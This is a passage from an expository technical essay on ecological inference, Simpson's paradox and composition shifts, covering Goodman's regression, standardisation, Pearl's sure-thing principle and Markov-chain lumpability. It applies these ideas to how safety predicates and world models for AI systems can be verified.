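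For rare harms, the bounds are usually weak. In district A, the rate of severe illness could be from 0 to 55 per 1,000 among the vaccinated and from 0 to 37 per 1,000 among the unvaccinated. For both districts together, either group's rate could be from 0 to 58 per 1,000, because all 58 cases might belong to one group. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) note in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* that the intervals for different groups almost always overlap in practice.

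### Drawing a line through the districts

Analysts can get a single answer by assuming that the districts are alike. If b₁ and b₀ were the same everywhere, the equation above would describe a straight line:

y = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)x

The line's height is the rate among unvaccinated people at x = 0 and the rate among vaccinated people at x = 1. This method is called Goodman's regression, after a 1953 paper by Leo Goodman. It also works if the rates differ between districts, as long as the differences are unrelated to x and to district size. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) mention in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* that Goodman warned against assuming that the rates are constant.

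Districts A and B violate the assumption, because districts with older residents have both more vaccination and more illness. The line through them gives 64 severe cases per 1,000 vaccinated people and −6 per 1,000 unvaccinated people, while the true rates are 16 and 42. The error is obvious here because a rate can't be negative, but a wrong estimate can also look plausible.

In Robinson's census figures, black people made up 3.2% of the population in four northern and western regions, and 4.1% of them were illiterate. In the other five regions, which include the South, they made up 17.9% of the population, and 19.2% of them were illiterate. A line through these two sets of regions puts illiteracy at 23.0% among black people and 2.0% among white people. The true figures were 16.3% and 2.7%, so the line exaggerates the gap by more than half.

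The error can also reverse the direction of a relationship. Kuriwaki and McCartan look at the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate. Counties with more black residents gave Wallace fewer votes in South Carolina, as one would expect, but more in North Carolina. This happened because white voters in North Carolina supported Wallace more strongly where more black people lived. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of black voters said they had supported him.

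The neighbourhood model, which David Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991, makes the opposite assumption, that everyone in a district has the same rate whatever group they belong to. Differences between groups then arise only from where people live. For districts A and B, the model gives 30.4 severe cases per 1,000 vaccinated people and 27.6 per 1,000 unvaccinated people, so it also wrongly puts the vaccinated rate higher.

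District data can't in general decide between these models. Suppose each group's rate rises with the district's vaccinated share, so that b₁ = a₁ + kx and b₀ = a₀ + kx. Substituting these into the equation for y gives

y = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀ + k)x

This is still a straight line, but its slope combines the difference between the groups, a₁ − a₀, with the effect of the district, k. Goodman's regression assumes that k is zero, while the neighbourhood model assumes that a₁ and a₀ are equal. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that a more general regression can test both models. Any such test needs its own assumptions, because every pair of rates within the Duncan and Davis bounds fits the district figures exactly.

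### King's combination and its critics

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with regression. For each district, the equation for y confines the unknown pair (b₁, b₀) to a line segment. King assumed that the pairs for all districts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that both rates stay between 0 and 1. He estimated the distribution's centre and spread from all the districts together, then used them to estimate where on its segment each district probably lies. No estimate can fall outside the bounds, so the method can't produce a rate of −6 per 1,000.

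Freedman, Klein, Ostland and Roberts criticised King's book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, in a 1998 review, which led to an exchange with King the following year. According to McCue's *foundations of the EI method*, their main point was that the procedure went wrong on some datasets. The bounds exclude impossible answers, but within them King's basic model still assumes that a group's rate is unrelated to its share of the district. Kuriwaki and McCartan count more than twenty later sets of authors who have proposed methods or adjustments. Parties to US voting rights cases regularly present courts with ecological inference estimates of how racial groups voted.

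### When the data do determine individual rates

McCartan and Kuriwaki state more exactly when unlimited aggregate data would determine individual rates, in which case the rates are called "identified". Their main condition is that, among districts with the same measured characteristics, a group's average rate is unrelated to its share of the population and to the district's size. This is rarely believable without any measured characteristics. In their air pollution example, it would imply that poor residents of Los Angeles and of rural Montana breathe equally polluted air on average.

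Suppose the analyst of districts A and B has data on age and finds another young district like A, but with 60% vaccinated and a rate of 18 per 1,000. The line through the two young districts gives 30 per 1,000 for the unvaccinated and 10 for the vaccinated, which are the true rates in district A. Comparing old districts in the same way would recover the rates in district B. This works only if vaccination varies among districts of the same age. If every young district had 40% vaccinated, the analyst could not draw the line. McCartan and Kuriwaki call this requirement positivity and say the literature has rarely recognised it. Their estimator uses machine learning to adjust for many characteristics at once.

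Analysts can't observe whether they have measured the right characteristics. But the condition implies that, among otherwise similar districts, the overall rate follows a straight line as the group's share changes, so a curve would be evidence against it. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a test based on this but warn that it has limited power. One reason, as the example with k shows, is that a district effect that is the same for both groups leaves the line straight.

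They recommend relying mainly on sensitivity analysis. The analyst imagines an unmeasured characteristic of districts and specifies how strongly it is related to the group's share and to the outcome, beyond what the measured characteristics explain. The analyst then calculates how far it could shift the estimate. The conclusion is fairly safe if only an implausibly strong characteristic could overturn it. The radon calculation has the same form. Smoking prevalence would have to fall by about 10 points per 37 becquerels, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

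Kuriwaki and McCartan tested methods of ecological inference on election data for which the true answers were known. All the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted, as the line through the 1930 census regions exaggerated the gap in illiteracy. One reason was that black voters in areas with many black residents differed from black voters elsewhere and had a disproportionate influence on the estimates. The methods also underestimated how many people split their votes between parties, because such voters were scarcest in the areas that most affected the regression. In their other paper, the researchers report that their new estimator did better than existing methods in simulations and on real data. Better adjustment helps, but it can't correct for a difference that the available characteristics don't capture.

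### What an assumption about direction adds

An analyst sometimes knows the direction of an effect but not its size. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) use such knowledge to narrow the bounds. They consider differences between two groups within the same neighbourhood, and differences between members of one group who live in neighbourhoods with different compositions. The neighbourhood model is exactly right if the groups don't differ within neighbourhoods, and Goodman's regression is exactly right if members of the same group don't differ systematically between neighbourhoods.

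Suppose we know only that vaccinated people are no more likely to fall ill than unvaccinated people in the same district. The true difference between the groups is then at most the neighbourhood model's +2.8 per 1,000. This rules out nearly half the range that the Duncan and Davis bounds allow.

Elzayn and colleagues also study the assumption, which they call contextual reinforcement, that both kinds of difference run in the same direction. If it holds, the true difference must lie between the neighbourhood model's estimate and Goodman's. The assumption would be wrong for districts A and B, where vaccinated people are ill less often than their unvaccinated neighbours, but both groups are ill more often in the district with more vaccination.

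| Method | Rate per 1,000, vaccinated | Rate per 1,000, unvaccinated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 16 | 42 | −26 |
| Duncan and Davis bounds | 0 to 58 | 0 to 58 | −58 to +58 |
| Goodman's regression | 64 | −6 | +70 |
| Neighbourhood model | 30.4 | 27.6 | +2.8 |
| Bounds if vaccinated people are no worse off than their neighbours | 0 to 30.4 | 27.6 to 58 | −58 to +2.8 |
| Bounds under contextual reinforcement | 30.4 to 58 | 0 to 27.6 | +2.8 to +58 |

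The correct assumption about direction gives a range that contains the true difference, but the range is too wide to show that vaccination is associated with less illness. Assuming contextual reinforcement gives a range entirely on one side of zero, which incorrectly implies that vaccination is associated with more illness.

The assumption is more plausible for Covid-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans, the case Elzayn and colleagues examine. If Republicans are more reluctant to be vaccinated, a mostly Republican county may also have policies and social norms that discourage it. The researchers linked about a million individual health records to voter registrations and found that both differences ran in the same direction. They then used county data to estimate that between 61% and 81% of Democrats and between 33% and 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. The range for the gap between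 the parties was about 67% narrower than the Duncan and Davis range and excluded zero. The health records don't represent the whole country, so they support the assumption without proving it.

### World models fitted to aggregates

A world model fitted only to district totals can still contain variables for the vaccinated and the unvaccinated, but their values depend partly on an assumption. Suppose a specification requires the rate of severe illness among unvaccinated people in districts A and B to be at most 35 per 1,000. In a model based on the neighbourhood assumption, the rate is 27.6, so a verifier could prove that the model meets the requirement even though the true rate is 42. The model reproduces both districts' overall rates exactly, so checking it against the district totals would not reveal the error.

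Predictions about the effects of actions depend even more on the assumption. If the system vaccinated everyone in both districts, the neighbourhood model would predict no change from the current 29 cases per 1,000, and Goodman's regression would predict a rise to 64. But the rate would fall to 15 if newly vaccinated people came to have the same rate as their vaccinated neighbours. A system that used Goodman's regression to minimise illness would therefore avoid vaccinating people.

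A verifier can't detect this, because its proof takes the model as given. Testing the assumption requires outside evidence, such as a sample of individual records. Without it, the model could represent every pair of rates that the totals allow, since world models in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can return a set of probability distributions. The strongest bound a verifier could then prove for the unvaccinated is 58 cases per 1,000, which is twice the overall rate but holds whichever residents fell ill.

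## What conditions rule a reversal out?

A reversal cannot occur when both sides of a comparison have the same composition, or when every subgroup rate on one side is below every subgroup rate on the other. If the composition has shifted only a little, a large enough change within the subgroups still moves the total in the same direction. These conditions are arithmetic and hold for any data. When none of them is met, an analyst has to know what caused the shift in composition before deciding whether to trust the total or the subgroup rates.

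### Equal composition

Suppose each subgroup has the same share w_g in both situations. Subtracting one overall rate from the other gives

R′ − R = Σ w_g r′_g − Σ w_g r_g = Σ w_g (r′_g − r_g)

If each subgroup's share of the population stays the same, the overall change is a weighted average of the subgroup changes, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If every subgroup's rate rises, the overall rate must then rise too. This holds even if the population's size changes.

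The simplest way to get equal composition is to assign treatment at random. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives an invented example without random assignment. The figures are recoveries, so higher is better.

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks harmful for men and for women but helpful overall, because men made up three-quarters of the patients who took it and only a quarter of those who didn't. Christensen (2014), in *Comment*, points out that random assignment would very rarely produce such a split. If researchers picked 40 of these 80 patients at random, they would pick 30 or more men about once in 134,000 attempts. In large samples, randomisation also approximately balances characteristics that nobody has measured.

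Randomising separately within each subgroup does not rule out a reversal if the proportion treated differs between subgroups. Researchers who randomly gave the drug to three-quarters of the men and a quarter of the women would end up with this table, and its bottom row would still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same danger in meta-analysis, where researchers combine several studies. Pooling patients from studies with different ratios of treated to untreated people can reverse the direction of an effect, so meta-analysts average the studies' effects instead.

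### Standardisation

When nobody can control the composition, an analyst can standardise the overall rates by computing both with the same fixed set of shares. Half the patients in Pearl's example are men, so men and women get equal weight, and the standardised recovery rate is 40% with the drug and 50% without it. Recovery is lower with the drug, as it is in both subgroups, which the proof for equal composition guarantees.

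The analyst chooses which shares to use. The online service's standardised rate rises from 5 to 6.25 per 1,000 with its original half-and-half mix, and from 2.6 to 3.4 with its later mix of 80% and 20%. No choice of shares can produce a decrease, because both groups got worse. When one group's rate rises and the other's falls, the choice can also determine the direction of the change. For example, if the first group's rate rises by 2 and the second's falls by 1, the standardised rate rises only when the first group has more than a third of the weight.

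Standardisation requires the subgroup rates, so an analyst who has only the two totals can't use it. It also removes only those differences in composition that the analyst has measured. The subgroup shares should come from the population of interest, whose composition may differ from that of the data. Christensen notes that researchers often fix how many people they sample from each subgroup, and the overall rate in their data then reflects their sampling plan.

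*De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes an algorithm that finds suitable subgroups automatically, by repeatedly dividing the data until treated and untreated people within each subgroup have similar characteristics. One of its examples is a government-funded job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more within both the black and non-black subgroups. Black people were more likely to have joined, and their incomes were lower to begin with.

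### Rates that do not overlap

An overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates. So if the lowest later rate is above the highest earlier rate, then

R ≤ max r_g < min r′_g ≤ R′

and the overall rate must have risen, whatever happened to the composition. The analyst doesn't need to know the shares at all.

This condition is very hard to meet. The online service would have met it only if low-risk users had ended up with a rate above 9 per 1,000, the original rate of the high-risk users. But someone who knows only the subgroup rates can't rule out a reversal with a weaker condition, because when the two ranges overlap, some choice of subgroup sizes always produces one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Yashaswini Mittal with the proof, published in 1991.

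Even without overlap, the overall rate can misstate the size of the change. Suppose two subgroups have rates of 1 and 2, which rise to 3 and 4, while the share of the lower-rate group grows from 10% to 90%. Each subgroup's rate rises by 2, but the overall rate rises by only 1.2, from 1.9 to 3.1.

### How large a shift can do harm?

Most real comparisons fall between these conditions: the composition has changed somewhat and the rates overlap. A bound can then show whether the change in composition was large enough to cause a reversal. It starts from one of the two ways to split a change in the overall rate into a part due to rates and a part due to composition:

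R′ − R = Σ w′_g (r′_g − r_g) + Σ r_g (w′_g − w_g)

Suppose every subgroup's rate rises by at least d. The left-hand sum is an average of those rises, so it is at least d.

For the other sum, define the composition shift as half the sum of the absolute changes in shares:

s = ½ Σ |w′_g − w_g|

This is the smallest fraction of the population that would have to change subgroup to turn one composition into the other. Some subgroups gain shares adding up to s, and others lose shares adding up to s. At worst, all the gains go to the subgroup with the lowest rate and all the losses come from the one with the highest. The composition sum is therefore at least −s(max r_g − min r_g), which gives

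**R′ − R ≥ d − s(max r_g − min r_g)**

If the composition shift times the spread of the earlier subgroup rates is less than d, the total must worsen. Splitting the change the other way gives the same bound with the later rates, so an analyst can use the smaller spread.

For the online service, d is 0.5 per 1,000, the shift is 0.3 and the spread of the earlier rates is 8. The product of the shift and the spread is 2.4, far more than 0.5, so the bound doesn't exclude a reversal. It does limit the fall in the overall rate to 1.9, and the actual fall was 1.6. A shift of less than 6.25 percentage points (0.5/8) would have guaranteed a rise. The true threshold was about 13 points, because the bound assumes a rise of only 0.5 in both groups, while the rate for high-risk users rose by 2. The bound is exact when there are two subgroups and both change by the same amount. In Pearl's example, the drug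 lowers recovery by 10 points in each group, but the shift of 0.5 times the spread of 40 points adds 20, which leaves the drug 10 points ahead overall.

In the comparison of Covid-19 fatality rates in Italy and China, the shift in age composition was large enough to allow a reversal. The age composition of confirmed cases shifted by 0.293 between the two countries. Italy's fatality rates ranged from 0% to 13.2% across age groups, so this shift could have changed the overall rate by up to 3.9 percentage points. Within each age group, Italy's rate was never more than 1.6 points below China's.

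The bound also implies that if the overall rate falls by more than s times the spread, at least one subgroup must have improved. The online service's rate would have had to fall by more than 2.4 to guarantee this. A comparative predicate that required this margin could not be reversed, and checking it would take only upper limits on the shift and the spread.

### Why odds ratios behave differently

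Good and Mittal (1987), in *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables*, studied when a measure for a combined population can fall outside the range of the subgroup measures, and how study design can prevent this. When the subgroup composition is equal, both the difference between two rates and their ratio stay within the range. The ratio does so because R′/R is a weighted average of the subgroup ratios r′_g/r_g, with weights w_g r_g/R. Their theorem also covers three less common measures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, but not the odds ratio.

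The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another. Medical researchers use it widely. Suppose two groups of equal size face these risks:

| | Risk with a system | Risk without it | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9 |
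| Group 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Both groups | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.33 | 5.44 |

The system multiplies the odds of harm by 9 in each group but by only 5.44 in the whole population, although the groups are the same size on both sides of the comparison. Odds grow faster as a probability approaches 1, so the odds at the average risk differ from the average of the odds. *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* (Dong, Cai and Zhao) cites a similar example by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a treatment has an odds ratio for death of 6.0 among men and 3.9 among women, but 2.75 among all patients. The treated and untreated groups each contain 50 men and 100 women.

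The direction of the odds ratio is still reliable, because the ratio is above 1 exactly when the risk is higher, but a limit on its size is unreliable. If an overall rate is below a ceiling, at least one subgroup's rate must be too. In this example, however, the whole population would meet a requirement that a system's odds ratio be at most 6, while both groups exceed it. The problem nearly vanishes for rare harms, since odds and probabilities differ by only about 1% when the risk is 1 in 100.

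### The sure-thing principle

Decision theory has its own version of the equal-composition rule. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman deciding whether to buy some property before an election. He would buy if the Democrat were certain to win, and also if the Republican were. Savage concluded that he should buy without knowing who will win, and called this the sure-thing principle.

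The sure-thing principle can fail. In a variation by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the election is for mayor, the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Suppose the purchase is worth 1 whoever wins, a Democratic victory is worth −10, and buying raises the chance of that victory from 50% to 70%. Buying then gains 1 but adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the businessman should not buy. The numbers fit the composition-shift bound, with d = 1, a shift of 0.2 and a spread of 10. *The Sure Thing*, a 2021 paper on the principle's foundations, also argues that the principle is not a law of logic.

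*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) states a version of the principle that does hold. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup and leaves each subgroup's share of the population unchanged, it also makes the outcome more likely overall. The proof is the same as for equal composition, because both overall probabilities are averages of the subgroup probabilities with identical weights.

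The proviso requires that the action not change the proportions of the subgroups. Jeffrey had proposed a stricter one, that the subgroups be statistically independent of the action. Pearl objects that this would exclude every study in which people choose their own treatment. Men in the drug example took the drug more often than women, but taking it did not change anyone's sex. If doctors gave it to everyone, the proportion of men would stay the same, so a drug that lowers the recovery rate in both sexes would lower the overall rate.

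The distinction also answers an apparent counterexample from Colin Blyth, who gave Simpson's paradox its name. A gambler can bet on the recovery of a patient drawn at random either from those who took the drug or from those who did not. Whether told that the patient is a man or a woman, the gambler would rather have bet on someone who did not take the drug. Yet without knowing the patient's sex, the gambler should prefer a patient who took the drug, because the chance of recovery is 50% with the drug and 40% without it. Pearl replies that the choice of bet changes the chance that the patient is a man, from 25% without the drug to 75% with it, so the proviso fails. Gong and Meng prove that a reversal always involves an inconsistency of this kind, which they call a sure loss. The two sides of the comparison are averages under rules that no consistent set of beliefs allows together.

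Pearl's proviso concerns only the sizes of the subgroups, so individuals may move between them as long as equal numbers move each way. The theorem then still holds for the overall rate, though the subgroup rates being compared no longer describe the same people.

An AI system's actions can easily violate the proviso by changing the subgroup shares. A system that sends most vaccine to towns may encourage villagers to move there, and one that manages an online service may drive high-risk users away. One protection is to define subgroups by characteristics the system cannot change, such as each resident's age and home district on the day the system starts. For a fixed set of residents, the shares are then the same under every policy, so comparing the system with a baseline cannot produce a reversal. The count must include every original resident, even those who later move away.

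### One table, three histories

When the composition does change, very different events can produce the same rates. The table below gives three histories that would each produce the online service's reported rates (up from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 for low-risk users and from 9 to 11 for high-risk users, but down from 5 to 3.4 overall). It shows the harm rates per 1,000 for the original million users.

| Original users | They moved to safer use | The provider relabelled them | They left the count |
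|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 in the low-risk group throughout | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 0.9 | 1 → 1.5 |
| 300,000 who changed group or left | 9 → 1.5 | 3 → 2.5 | 9 → 11 |
| 200,000 in the high-risk group throughout | 9 → 11 | 18 → 11 | 9 → 11 |
| All original users | 5 → 3.4 | 5 → 3.4 | 5 → 6.25 |

If 300,000 people began to use the service in a safer way, the aggregate is right, because the same million users suffer 1,600 fewer cases of harm a year. The subgroup rates are also right, and they show an increase in risk for the other 700,000 users that can't be seen in the total.

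Relabelling makes the subgroup rates misleading. Here the provider moved its safest high-risk users into the low-risk group. Their rate of 3 was below the high-risk average of 9 but above the low-risk average of 1, so moving them raised both averages. A predicate that forbids any rise in a subgroup's rate would fail, even though everyone became safer.

American SAT scores show the same pattern. The figures come from *Monotone regrouping, regression, and Simpson's Paradox* (Rinott and Tam, 2003), as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

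| Grade average at school | Verbal score, 1992 | Verbal score, 2002 | Change in score | Share of students, 1992 → 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 619 | 607 | −12 | 5% → 7% |
| A | 575 | 565 | −10 | 12% → 17% |
| A− | 546 | 538 | −8 | 14% → 17% |
| B | 486 | 479 | −7 | 52% → 47% |
| C | 434 | 424 | −10 | 17% → 11% |

Scores fell by 7 to 12 points at every grade, but the overall average rose. The Encyclopedia reports a rise of 15 points, from 501 to 516, although the shares and scores in the table imply a smaller one, from about 503 to 507. The reversal probably happened because schools had become more generous with grades. The best B students of 1992 would have received an A− in 2002. Moving them up lowers the B average, and it also lowers the A− average if they were weaker than the existing A− students. Rinott and Tam show that this kind of regrouping makes such a reversal natural. It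 would be a mistake to conclude from the rows that students were getting worse.

Doctors call a medical version of this stage migration. When better tests find milder cases of a disease, people with barely detectable illness move from the healthy group to the sick group. They are less healthy than the people who remain in the healthy group but healthier than those already in the sick group, so average survival rises in both, even if no treatment has improved. Pearl connects this to a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to.

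The aggregate misleads when people leave the population it counts. In the last column, 300,000 high-risk users have moved elsewhere, where they face the same risk of 11 per 1,000, and 300,000 new low-risk users have replaced them. The provider's rate of 3.4 per 1,000 is correct for its current users, but the rate among the original users is now 6.25 per 1,000. Standardising to the original composition also gives 6.25.

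The provider's yearly report would be identical in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires records that follow the original users, including those who have left.

### Confounders and mediators

Whether to use the overall figure or the subgroup figures also depends on how the subgroups relate to the action. If the rows of Pearl's drug table described blood pressure after treatment instead of sex, with "normal" replacing "men" and "low" replacing "women", the conclusion would change even though every number stayed the same.

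In the original story, sex is a confounder because it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, so the subgroup figures are right and the drug lowers recovery by 10 points. Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which the drug acts. Three-quarters of the patients on the drug ended up with normal blood pressure, compared with a quarter of the others, and patients with normal blood pressure recovered more often. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out this benefit. If nothing else differs between the patients, the overall figures are right and the drug raises recovery by 10 points. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made the same point in 1981 with an example in which the third variable was a plant's height.

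Pearl's back-door criterion is a general rule for measuring the effect of an action by comparing people within subgroups. The variable that defines the subgroups must not be an effect of the action, and it must block every path between action and outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. Sex meets the criterion because it blocks the path that runs from the drug through sex to recovery. Blood pressure after treatment does not, because the drug affects it. When a variable meets the criterion, standardising to the whole population's composition gives the effect of the action.

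Birth control pills provide a well-known case, which the philosopher Germund Hesslow introduced in 1976. The pill can cause thrombosis, a dangerous clotting of the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. These invented figures show how the two effects can combine:

| | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 10,000 women who are not pregnant | 2 | 4 |
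| Cases per 10,000 pregnant women | 20 | 24 |
| Share of women who become pregnant | 40% | 2% |
| Cases per 10,000 women overall | 9.2 | 4.4 |

The pill raises the risk in both groups but halves the number of cases, because far fewer women become pregnant. The overall figures are the right ones for a health authority that wants to know how the pill affects the total number of cases. A woman who would otherwise use another reliable contraceptive should look at the row for women who are not pregnant, where the pill doubles the risk.

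The philosopher S. Memetea argued in a 2015 thesis that cases like this leave the paradox unresolved, because the causal model alone doesn't determine which effect matters. Pearl replied in a 2016 blog post, *The riddle that would not die*, that investigators can be expected to know their own question, and that a conflict between a direct and a total effect surprises nobody. For example, smallpox inoculation killed some recipients but reduced deaths overall. It is fair to expect a researcher to know which effect matters, but this means that whoever writes a safety predicate has to state which effect it should limit.

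Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, raise a question that does require comparing people within levels of a mediator. In 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But most departments showed no significant bias against women, and a few admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

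If an applicant's sex influences the choice of department, department is a mediator, as pregnancy is in Hesslow's example. The university-wide gap of 9 points then measures the total effect of sex on admission. But the question was whether admissions committees treated women worse than men, which is a direct effect, so the relevant comparison is within departments. That comparison doesn't show why women applied where they did, or whether discrimination earlier in life influenced their choices.

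An action can also depend on the outcome it is meant to change. Doctors often increase a drug's dose until it works, so the patients who respond least receive the most, and higher doses are associated with weaker effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the drug-titration paradox. An AI system that sends extra vaccine to the districts with the most illness would create the same pattern, and a comparison between districts could make the extra vaccine look harmful.

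Even a characteristic that exists before treatment can mislead if it is a common effect of two other causes, which Pearl calls a collider. Two fair coin flips are independent, but if you know that at least one landed tails, learning that one landed heads tells you the other landed tails. In the same way, comparing people with the same value of a collider can create an association that the action did not cause. Teng and Lin's algorithm can't detect colliders, so its users have to exclude them.

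### Disputes over the causal account

Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues deny that Simpson's paradox is about causes at all. They describe two bags of marbles:

| Share of marbles that are red | Bag 1 | Bag 2 | Both bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big marbles | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Small marbles | 480 of 600 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

In each bag, big marbles are red more often than small ones, but when the bags are combined, small marbles are red more often. The example involves no causation, yet people still find the result surprising. Only 12% of the university students surveyed correctly answered that an inequality that holds in both subgroups need not hold in the total.

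Pearl answers by distinguishing the reversal, which is arithmetic, from the paradox, which is the feeling that a reversal is impossible. He argues that people quickly get used to arithmetic oddities, but that a drug that is bad for men, bad for women and good for people continues to seem absurd because, read causally, it is absurd. Dong and colleagues accept that the marbles are a genuine case but doubt that it matters in practice. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a million if size had nothing to do with which bag a marble went into. If someone sorted the marbles by size and colour, the example has a causal story.

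This dispute is mostly about psychology and does not affect the theorems. Equal composition rules out a reversal among marbles as it does among patients. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also agree that causes matter when someone has to decide what to do, as anyone who relies on a safety bound must.

Armistead (2014), in *Resurrecting the Third Variable*, objects to the advice to ignore subgroups when the third variable is not a cause of the treatment and outcome. Armistead argues that such a variable can still reveal flaws in a study or point to an unmeasured factor, and that sometimes neither the total nor the subgroups can be trusted. Christensen agrees that a variable like blood pressure after treatment is worth studying, since a patient not taking the drug whose blood pressure is low might sensibly switch to it. But the variable can't help a doctor choose the initial treatment, because its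 value isn't known yet, and adjusting for it would distort the estimate of the drug's effect. Pearl also accepts that under some causal structures both the total and the subgroup figures are wrong, and the analyst needs further variables.

Dong and colleagues raise the stronger objection that a reversal can require a causal explanation without involving a confounder. In one example, from evolutionary biology, selfish animals average more offspring than altruistic ones in each of two groups (4 to 3 and 2 to 1) but fewer overall (2.4 to 2.6). This can happen if most altruists ended up in the more fertile group by chance when a larger population split. In another example, the heights of a class of American children and the mathematical knowledge of a class of Chinese children are unrelated in any single year, but rise together over six years because both classes are growing up.

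Their remaining example concerns a variable that is itself a total. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In their invented data, half of all patients develop heart disease whether their total cholesterol is high or low. But among patients with the same level of HDL, the disease rate is about 4.4 percentage points higher when total cholesterol is high. The share of patients with high HDL is 42% in the low-cholesterol group and 67.5% in the high-cholesterol group. Multiplying that shift of 0.258 by the 17.1-point difference in disease rates between the HDL groups also gives about 4.4 points, which cancels the increase.

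In all three examples the composition differs between the two sides, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge it must, so the examples don't contradict the theorem on equal composition. They do refute the claim that finding the confounder resolves every case. HDL is part of total cholesterol, not a cause of it. "Raise total cholesterol" does not describe a definite action, since its effect depends on which component rises. Dong and colleagues recommend replacing the total with LDL and HDL as separate variables.

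## When can an aggregate serve as a state variable in a world model?

An aggregate can serve as a state variable if its present value and the system's actions are enough to predict its next value. An average harm rate often fails this test, because populations with the same average can develop differently. Even an average that passes the test perfectly may be inadequate for safety, because a model that contains only the average can't represent a limit on harm to a subgroup. If the system acts on the aggregate, every available way of producing a given value must also have the same effects.

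### When the average predicts itself

A Markov chain is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out when one can merge the states of such a chain into blocks and still have a Markov chain. Let p(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j. The chain is lumpable if, for any two blocks A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

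Σ p(i, j) = Σ p(i′, j) for all i and i′ in A, summing over the states j in B

Merging then costs nothing in prediction, because knowing the exact state within a block would not change the forecast of the next block.

The epidemic model that counts only susceptible, infectious and recovered people meets this condition if people in the same category are interchangeable. It fails if the residents of one district meet twice as many people as everyone else, because a hundred infectious people there would cause more new infections than a hundred elsewhere, though the model's count would be the same.

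Average harm rates can fail in the same way. For example, a large population might have three risk groups, whose members sometimes change groups from year to year.

| Risk group | Harm rate per 1,000 | Changes by next year | Members' average rate next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | None | 1 |
| Medium | 5 | None | 5 |
| High | 9 | 20% move to the low-risk group | 7.4 |

If everyone is in the medium-risk group, the overall rate R is 5 this year and 5 next year. If half the people are low-risk and half are high-risk, R is also 5 this year, but next year it is (1 + 7.4)/2 = 4.2. The state of the population is its composition, and a model that keeps only R merges all compositions with the same rate into one block. These two compositions start in the same block and move to different ones, so the chain is not lumpable, and no formula can predict next year's rate from this year's rate alone.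 If there were only two groups, with fixed, known rates, R would determine the composition and the problem would not arise.

A small change to the example makes the average a valid state. If 20% of medium-risk people also move to the low-risk group each year, their average rate next year is 4.2. In all three groups, a person with rate r this year then has an expected rate of 0.2 + 0.8r next year. Because this rule is linear, the population average follows it too, so R′ = 0.2 + 0.8R for any mix of the groups. This year's average therefore predicts next year's exactly, even though some people face nine times the risk of others.

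### Two repairs

One repair is to add the population's composition to the state. In this example, two of the three group shares are enough, since the three add up to 1. The number of possible compositions grows quickly with the number of groups. A population of 1,000 has about half a million with three groups and about 3 × 10²¹ with ten.

The other repair keeps R as the only variable and lets the model return an interval. In the original example, a population with R = 5 must have equal low-risk and high-risk shares. Call each share h, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Next year's rate is 5 − 1.6h, so it lies between 4.2 and 5. A verifier could use this interval to prove that the rate will not exceed 5, but not that it will stay below 4.5, even when it would.

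An interval model also allows some histories that can't happen, such as a rate of 5 followed by 4.2 in each of the next two years. Only the half-and-half population falls from 5 to 4.2, and its next rate is 3.56. The model allows a second year at 4.2 because it records only R, and a population of 20% low-risk and 80% medium-risk people also has a rate of 4.2 and would stay there.

Gong and Meng treat unknown compositions similarly, letting the shares take any values that add up to 1. For the online service in its later years, the overall rate could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 11 per 1,000. Partial knowledge narrows the interval. If the provider can guarantee that high-risk users never exceed 20% of the total, the upper end falls to 3.4.

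### What a sound abstraction preserves

The interval model is a sound abstraction of the model with three risk groups. Dalrymple and colleagues define the term in a footnote. Let f be the dynamics of the detailed model, which give a probability distribution over the next state. An abstraction consists of a set of abstract states, a relation a that assigns one or more abstract states to each detailed state, and dynamics g for the abstract states. It is sound if

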